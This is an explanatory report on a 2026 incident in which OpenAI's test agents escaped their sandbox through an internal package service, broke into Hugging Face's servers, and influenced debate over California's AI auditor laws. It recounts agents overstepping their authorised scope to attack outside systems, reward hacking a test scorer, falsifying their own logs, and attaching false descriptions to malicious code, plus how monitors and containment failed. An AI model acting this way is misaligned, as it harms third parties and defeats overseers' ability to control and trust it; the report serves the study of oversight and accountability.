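# The July 2026 OpenAI Agent Sandbox Incident and California's September 2026 AI Auditor Laws

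## The July incident, the September laws and the claim that links them

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The signing came in a week with a lot of news about AI safety, and commentators told a story in which the break-in led to the laws. "Led to" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

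### Agents, sandboxes, evaluations and audits

An AI *agent* is a model set up to use software tools over many steps, such as running code, opening web pages and moving files, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. To prevent damage, developers run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their activity away from other systems and the internet. The isolation is often incomplete. KQED, reporting on a separate escape that OpenAI had disclosed on 20 July, described a sandbox whose only path to the open internet was an internal service that fetches software packages. The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped through the same kind of service.

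A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. When testing a dangerous skill, they may switch off some safeguards to find the upper limit of the model's ability, as OpenAI did in July.

In a *third-party audit*, someone from outside the company examines whether it has the controls and procedures it ought to have, and whether they work. An evaluation can find that a model is able to break into a server, while an audit can find that nobody at the company was watching the logs while it tried. The auditor laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 April 2025, presented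 such audits as a recent answer to the question of how the public can know that AI systems are safe.

A *frontier developer* is, loosely, a company that trains the most capable models. California's SB 53 defines it as one that trains models using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) announced the signing of the law on 29 September 2025. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety frameworks. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discussed the choices California still faced in applying the law.

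### What happened in July and what Newsom signed in September

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet on 8 July, found Hugging Face login credentials exposed there on 10 July, and within days had gained deep access to the company's servers while searching for answers to the test. No human had told them to do this. Hugging Face's staff caught the intrusion and made it public on 16 July in the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released,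 and a more capable research model.

The September laws cover AI auditors. SB 813, whose signed text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), bars anyone unregistered from carrying out covered AI audits after that date. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, and the signing-day release from the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the framework voluntary.

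That author, state senator Jerry McNerney, is a Democrat from Pleasanton. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, wrote AB 1405. The two started with separate bills and later agreed to amend them to work together. They announced the plan in an undated release from McNerney's office, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

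State senator Scott Wiener's main role came before the incident. In 2024 the legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made leading AI companies undergo a third-party audit every year. That requirement was stronger than the one in the 2026 legislation, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom later signed Wiener's narrower follow-up, SB 53, which left the audits out, as Mission Local recounts. Wiener was also a coauthor of AB 1405 when Bauer-Kahan introduced it. In early September 2026, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a slower pace of development. Their statement, published by Wiener's office as *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, cited the new reports on OpenAI's agents.

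OpenAI ran the test that went wrong and then backed the laws. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reported in late August that the company wanted a tougher version of SB 53, which it had once opposed. On the day of the signing, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed both auditor bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, which seems to conflict with Constantin's account.

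Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, also endorsed the auditor bills. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* covered escapes from internal testing at both companies that summer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning over what he regarded as irresponsible development at the company and its competitors.

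### Timeline

The bills' dates are on public trackers, which copy the legislature's own entries. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025) has the text Bauer-Kahan first filed, FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) has the early votes on McNerney's bill, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* has the date AB 1405 stalled. The source for the signing is a news report, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

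| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | McNerney introduces SB 813; Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1405 | FastDemocracy; LegiPlex |
| 29 August 2025 | A committee holds AB 1405 back | LegiScan |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Governor Gavin Newsom's office |
| 27 January 2026 | The Senate passes SB 813, 31 votes to 7 | FastDemocracy |
| 8 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
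| 16 and 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion; OpenAI says its models did it | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| 10 August 2026 | State officials answer lawmakers' questions about the incident at a hearing | Mission Local |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its full report; the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an outside one | OpenAI |
| 30 August 2026 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes to SB 813, 37 votes to 0 | GovBuddy |
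| 8 September 2026 | SB 813 reaches the governor; Coxon announces his resignation | GovBuddy; PBS |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | StateScoop |
| 10 November 2026 | The Carnegie Endowment publishes a report on carrying out SB 53 | Ziosi |

### Four readings of the claim

Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, wrote on 27 July that the incident should create the urgency to build standards for evaluating AI risks and handling incidents. By September, writers were discussing the incident and the California bills together. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that SB 813 had passed and that METR's inquiry into the incident had cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI had supplied free. McNerney's office reposted the article on the senator's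 site. The think tank CSIS covered both subjects in one episode of a weekly programme, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gave the broadest account, linking the summer's cyber incidents, Coxon's resignation, a US Senate bill and California's two laws in a single story of politicians reacting to a loss of control.

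The link is often implied by mentioning the incident and the laws together. Stated outright, the claim is that the July incident led to the auditor laws, which could mean at least four things. The incident may have given rise to the bills (origin), changed their text (content), got them through the legislature (passage), or prompted or hastened the governor's signature (signing). These are separate questions, since an incident that had nothing to do with writing a bill can still be the reason a governor signs it.

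The bills' filing dates are strong but not conclusive evidence of whether the laws originated with the July incident, because California legislators sometimes replace a bill's entire contents late in a session and keep its number. It is therefore necessary to date the auditor provisions themselves. If drafts from before July already provided for outside bodies to assess AI systems and for a state list of auditors, the laws did not originate with the incident. If the earlier drafts dealt with another subject and the auditor provisions were added only after the disclosures, the incident could still be their origin.

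The claim that the incident shaped the content of the laws can be tested by comparing the last draft from before 16 July, when Hugging Face went public, with the text that Newsom signed. New provisions that match the facts of the incident, such as rules on isolating models during tests or a duty to warn a company whose systems a model has entered, would support the claim. Changes on unrelated points, such as which department runs the scheme, would count against it, as would changes that legislators had announced before that date. Timing alone is weak evidence, since legislators amend many bills in the last weeks of a session regardless of the news. A committee analysis that gave the incident as the reason for an amendment would be much stronger evidence.

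Members who switched sides and cited the incident, opponents who withdrew their objections after July, or a stalled bill that suddenly moved would suggest that the incident helped a bill pass. A bill that already had votes to spare would count against that claim. The tallies on SB 813 aren't enough to settle the question. Seven senators voted against the bill in January and none did in August, but the two votes were on different texts, and senators who disliked the January version may simply have preferred the later one. Floor speeches, or letters from the groups that lobbied on the bill, could help show whether the incident or the new text changed their position.

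The incident's effect on the signing is the hardest to test, because it depends on Newsom's reasons. The strong claim is that he would have refused to sign without the incident, and the weak claim is that he would have signed anyway, but later. Signs that he had been leaning towards a veto would support the strong claim. Unusual speed would support the weak one. SB 813 reached him at 4 p.m. on 8 September, and he signed it the next day. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes him acting on a wave of technology bills that month, so the quick signature may have been routine for the season.

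Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* tied the signing to a different and much more recent event, Coxon's resignation the day before. In StateScoop's report, Newsom's best-known remark on the laws, that concerns raised in "recent incidents" reinforced the case for safeguards, can seem to be about Hugging Face. According to Gizmodo, he was answering a question from Politico about Coxon's concerns.

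The two triggers are compatible. July's events may have helped to bring about Coxon's warning, or the attention it got, and the warning may then have influenced the governor. An argument for this indirect route needs evidence for both steps. The Business Journal (2026) mentioned the summer's escapes in its report on the resignation, but mentioning the events together is not evidence for either step.

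Defenders of the passage and signing readings usually have in mind what political scientists call a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem and helps proposals already in circulation. A focusing event need not have inspired the proposal it helps, but it must be identifiable. That is difficult here because Newsom spoke of incidents in the plural, and there had been several by September. Evidence that the summer's escapes as a group influenced the governor or the legislature would not show how much of that influence came from the break-in at Hugging Face.

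## What the companies' own investigations found

A focusing event has to be identifiable, and the July incident is a good candidate because both companies investigated it and published their findings. OpenAI examined the agents, and Hugging Face examined the systems the agents entered. The investigations can show what happened and when the public first learned each part of it, which limits what could have influenced anyone in Sacramento on a given date. They can't show what moved a legislator or the governor.

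### Notes between agents, May to early July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and involved the internal software package service through which the agents later got out. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to break into the package service, but saved a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the service asking others to upload it.

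Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could use the service without breaking in. On 26 May, agents reached the open internet through it for the first time.

Some agents used Hugging Face without permission that same day. They found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to create a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

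The model that later did most of the damage started training on 11 June, according to a talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. The software developer Willison (2026) reconstructed the order of events from that talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The model therefore trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open.

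On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service and kept them for eight days, running commands on the service and sharing the results. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the service and it stopped working. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs that the service had been taken over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' logins and rebuilt the service with the known route to administrator rights blocked. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

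### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

The repairs kept the agents offline for about a day after testing resumed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. The agents got past the controls, first at OpenAI and then at Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials exposed online.

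On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as their base for the rest of the campaign. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a production machine there. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

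According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and submitted a change for review, but nobody accepted the change and it never reached a product.

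The best-known figure for the size of the attack, about 17,600 actions, comes from the victim, Hugging Face. On 27 July the company published a second, much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. A companion animation, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total, 17,613. The daily numbers in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same total, with 7,677 of the actions on 11 July.

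That figure includes two days of preparation before the agents got into Hugging Face's own machines, where they spent only about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. It therefore overstates what happened inside the company, but it is probably too low for the whole campaign because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

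The daily count had dropped to 3,892 by 12 July and to 1,130 on the last day. Hugging Face's defenders were closing off the agents' access, and OpenAI credited them with stopping the attack. But the outside researchers whom OpenAI let study the agents found a second reason. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It isn't clear how long the intrusion would have continued if the runs had been longer.

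### What the agents left alone

Despite that access, the harm to users was small. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test, and they read no customer records except technical data about searches.

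OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised one customer's application but not Modal's platform. By 28 July, OpenAI had also found that agents had used credentials exposed online to access one account on each of four other services during the incident. The agents used two of these accounts to relay traffic and store data, and only read from the other two.

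These assurances are narrower than they may sound. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, pointed out that an intruder may have been able to change a package even if no unauthorised package shipped. The altered repository is an example. Likewise, some data may have been taken even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying. The findings are mostly about Hugging Face's customers, but the company itself lost source code and had to replace a great many credentials.

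### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses an AI model to sort real security signals from background noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the attack. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. The repairs that Hugging Face listed on 16 July included a change to its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had peaked on a Saturday, and the wording suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

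The investigators then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and used it on their own servers. They could reconstruct much of what the attacker had done, but they didn't know which company's model had carried out the attack.

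OpenAI did not know who was behind the breach either. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI contacted the company as a concerned customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. By then, OpenAI's agents had been going online without permission for more than a week.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, unrelated to Hugging Face, finally prompted OpenAI's response. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool detected their unusual use of login credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud and took full control of one of the machines running their sandbox. The clean-up in the first hours of 20 July included removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

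The responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account among the attacker's traces. This confirmed the link between the two incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, 21 July.

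In that first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for the attack on OpenAI's own systems but overstates the company's role in discovering the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August account, the connection became clear only after the two companies compared credentials.

The announcement left out many details, and OpenAI soon faced pressure to release more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* covered a 25 July post in which Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others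 to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. The full report came a month later.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet when they should not have been able to. The people who later dealt with the outage did not learn how significant this was.

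The clearest warning came on 27 June, the day after agents took over the package service. A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. These two uses would make the July intrusion possible. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI's report gives no reason for that advice. The agents continued for another week, until the service failed under their traffic.

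The outage was another chance to stop, and the responders on 5 July found that something had gained administrator rights. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier, or understand why communication between agents mattered. They appear to have treated the problem as a compromised server that needed repair. The tests that had caused the problem resumed after the server was repaired.

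So the failure was more in getting what some employees knew to the people who could act on it than in detection. OpenAI accepted much of this in August, writing that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It has since promised clearer rules on who must be told about such signals and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

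OpenAI monitors the chain of thought of some of its models, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it was not doing so on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, after improving its monitors to detect this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test in response, and on 27 June staff let the agents continue after receiving an alert and understanding a good part of it.

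The missed warnings matter to the argument about the auditor laws because they concern a company's internal controls, which the laws' audits are meant to examine. But the public learned of them late. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk includes neither the May observation nor the 27 June alert. OpenAI described both on 26 August, more than a month after the break-in became public. That was four days before the Senate's final vote on SB 813 and two weeks before Newsom signed it, so there were only a few days in which these particular failures could have changed the bills.

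### The two models

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never released. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it. Agents running on this model found the exposed Hugging Face credentials, were the first to enter the company's servers, and carried out the main chain of attacks from there. Most of the credentials and private data taken from Hugging Face went through these agents.

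GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an attack that others had worked out, ran code on another Hugging Face machine and obtained temporary credentials from it. It then tried to get further into the system, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked it. Another Sol agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset.

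Sol's involvement matters because customers were already using it, though OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous requests and reduced other safeguards in the version it tested. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but OpenAI was testing its own product. Sol's record also suggests that a model that did not lead the attack could still repeat parts of it once another agent had shared the method.

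On 21 July, OpenAI called the research model a "pre-release model", which sounded like its next product. A week later, it said that the model was a prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report added that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of the package service. That model was related to Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, although OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages. The July statement was still true because these agents attacked OpenAI's systems and not Hugging Face's, but it covered only the Hugging Face attack.

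By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the files that contain the models. Six days later, it found one more version still running and shut it down too.

### Did the models "escape"?

Most early accounts described the incident as a breakout. CNBC reported in its headline that the models had broken out of their training environment. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model "broke its way out". Platformer also described a breakout in *A big week for AI denialism* and complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

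Security specialists were more critical. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called the incident "a classic containment failure". It recommended isolating such tests much more strictly and warned that a company announcing how dangerous its model is may also be advertising it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the announcement public relations first and an apology second.

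There are good grounds for calling the incident a breakout. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to get online, and the agent then found a way round them. The flaws involved were new, and even a competently built sandbox can fail when an attacker finds flaws that nobody knew about. There is some outside evidence that they were new. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that the package software's developer had released fixes for eight separate flaws and credited OpenAI's staff with reporting them.

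Some of the flaws were new, but that excuses the first failure better than the later ones. OpenAI wrote in August that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Yet by July, according to its own chronology, agents had already used the same package service to pass notes, get onto the internet and make themselves administrators. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and reconnected the agents to the service. It removed the service from the research environment only after the alert of 19 July, and it has since begun to put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation.

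Hugging Face also wrote that the agent "escaped its sandbox". In the passage that Schneier reproduced, it cites OpenAI's announcement for what happened inside OpenAI, so on this point it is repeating OpenAI's account, although its statement is sometimes taken as confirmation from the victim.

The two descriptions are compatible, and people who argue over the word "escape" are often arguing about blame. The word can make the model sound like the only party that did anything, but Schneier used it while arguing that OpenAI might deserve prosecution. Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988, and called that too "an experiment that escaped the lab". On the evidence, the agents did break through barriers, and OpenAI had weeks of notice that the barriers were weak. That notice makes the stronger case for auditing, since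 an outside auditor can check whether a company acts on its own alerts.

### How far Hugging Face's logs back up OpenAI's account

The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about the events of May and June. The company caused the incident, held the records and decided what to publish. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working in support of OpenAI's outside lawyers. The Wijk team was more independent and took no payment beyond free use of the models, but its task was to study the agents' behaviour, not the training incidents or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had noted it.

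OpenAI's account is more likely to be incomplete than false. Much of it embarrasses the company, and a company inventing a story is unlikely to have included the advice of 27 June. OpenAI disclosed that on-call staff let the test run, but not how senior they were, what they thought the risk was, or whether anyone disagreed.

The agents also tampered with their own records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All of this falsification was small in scale, and the two statements may refer to different sets of logs. The falsification is still a reason to value evidence that the agents could not edit so easily.

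Hugging Face has evidence that supports OpenAI's account. The strongest is its notice of 16 July, which the company wrote without knowing that OpenAI was involved and so could not have fitted to OpenAI's story. The notice described an autonomous system of agents that entered through a data-processing machine, collected credentials and spread through several clusters over a weekend, with more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's report gives no count of events but agrees with the rest. The credentials matched on 20 July also link the two companies' records, and that match would be very hard to explain if the companies had been looking at different attacks.

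The timeline of 27 July is more detailed but somewhat less independent. Hugging Face drew on its own platform's logs and on agents' logs it retrieved from their base on Modal while fighting off the intrusion. By then it was also working with OpenAI, which contributed to the analysis and had given Hugging Face's team special access to its models for cyber defence.

A third body of evidence emerged in September, when outside researchers found and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left across public web links. The results were published on 25 September as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. By then, Hugging Face had confirmed that the code matched what its own investigators had found. It had not known about these links, which had been public for two months, but said that their contents duplicated material it already had.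 The find supports the companies' account of the intrusion and shows that their published reports left out a good deal of detail.

This outside evidence is strongest for 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face could see commands arriving on its machines, but it could not tell from its logs which of OpenAI's models had issued them or what OpenAI's staff had known two weeks earlier.

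## What outside investigators and tests say about the agents' behaviour

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its servers, but not why agents taking a test would attack another company. The best evidence on that question is the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, which OpenAI holds. At the end of July, OpenAI let three outside researchers read some of it. Their findings can show whether the people who cited the incident understood it, though not why anyone in Sacramento voted for a bill or signed it. The conditions the researchers worked under soon became part of the argument over who should check AI companies.

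### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked as a contractor for METR.

On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Most were about what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid anything. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

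The plan was for one two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording the reasoning and actions of one agent, and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the researchers couldn't tell how much was missing. On a second visit in early August, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from a random sample, looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

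OpenAI then invited the researchers back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they sampled 100 messages and believed they had traced 99 of them to agents in the set. They did not discover the falsified commands in the transcripts until this visit.

The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so AI agents did most of the reading. They searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. The researchers read selected excerpts themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

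### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

In ExploitGym, the agent must use one particular flaw in a program to reach the hidden answer, called a flag. Sometimes the flaw can't be used that way, which makes the task impossible. The test's creators did not intend this but estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. An agent with an impossible task started the main message board on 8 July by posting a request for help.

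Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a general way to produce flags without doing the tasks. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to make a cheat look like a genuine solution. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn about this check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and an agent could have passed by handing in its flag.

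The agents were looking for any records of other ExploitGym runs that Hugging Face held, because these might reveal how the scorer worked. The researchers used AI agents to label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and one transcript could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
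| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The researchers had no time to check the labels closely, so the exact counts are not very reliable. The broad ranking is easier to trust because it matches the projects that dominated the message board before the attack.

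Many agents also did work that couldn't improve their own scores. Some risked their own tasks or ended their runs early so that other agents could learn how the scorer responded. The volunteers were usually agents near the end of their budgets, and other agents sometimes put heavy pressure on them.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another declined to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have meant manipulating a real person. Such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. A search of every transcript found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

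When agents tried to hide something, they were mostly trying to get past automated systems, such as the scorer and security checks. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, agents attached bland, false descriptions to malicious files and code changes on Hugging Face.

### The free credits and the choice of analyst

The researchers used the free credits, which they estimate were worth about $400,000, to analyse OpenAI's data with OpenAI's model. The credits weren't income and gave the researchers little motive to go easy on the company.

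The researchers' dependence on OpenAI is a bigger problem than bribery. OpenAI decided how fast they could run the model, and it raised the limit tenfold between their first and last visits. If a less cooperative company had kept the original limit, the investigation would have covered much less. An auditor under SB 813 could face the same difficulty whenever its work requires a developer's computing power.

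The choice of model is harder to defend. The researchers relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The Next Web reported only that the model came from the same family as one that took part. The researchers never caught the model lying, but they wrote that they could not rule it out. They did catch mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

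Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

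This weakness affects some findings more than others. The messages exist as files, and a simple text search picked out most of the transcripts, so there is little doubt that agents collaborated on a huge scale. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less certain, because it depends on Sol detecting deception. The reasons in the table and the figure of 700 attackers also depend on Sol's reading.

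Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the investigation had tested whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and that the idea had failed. That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers wrote that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help, and their checks that the data was complete worked. Using a model from another company would have removed the particular worry about Sol, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

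METR's admitted reliance on good working relationships with AI companies may matter more than the credits, though it has received less notice. The researchers wrote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They said these concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100.

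A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that laws might have to require it for serious incidents. The comparison is fair. METR had real access and used it well, but only had it because OpenAI chose to grant it.

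### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, or reaching a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to a high score more likely.

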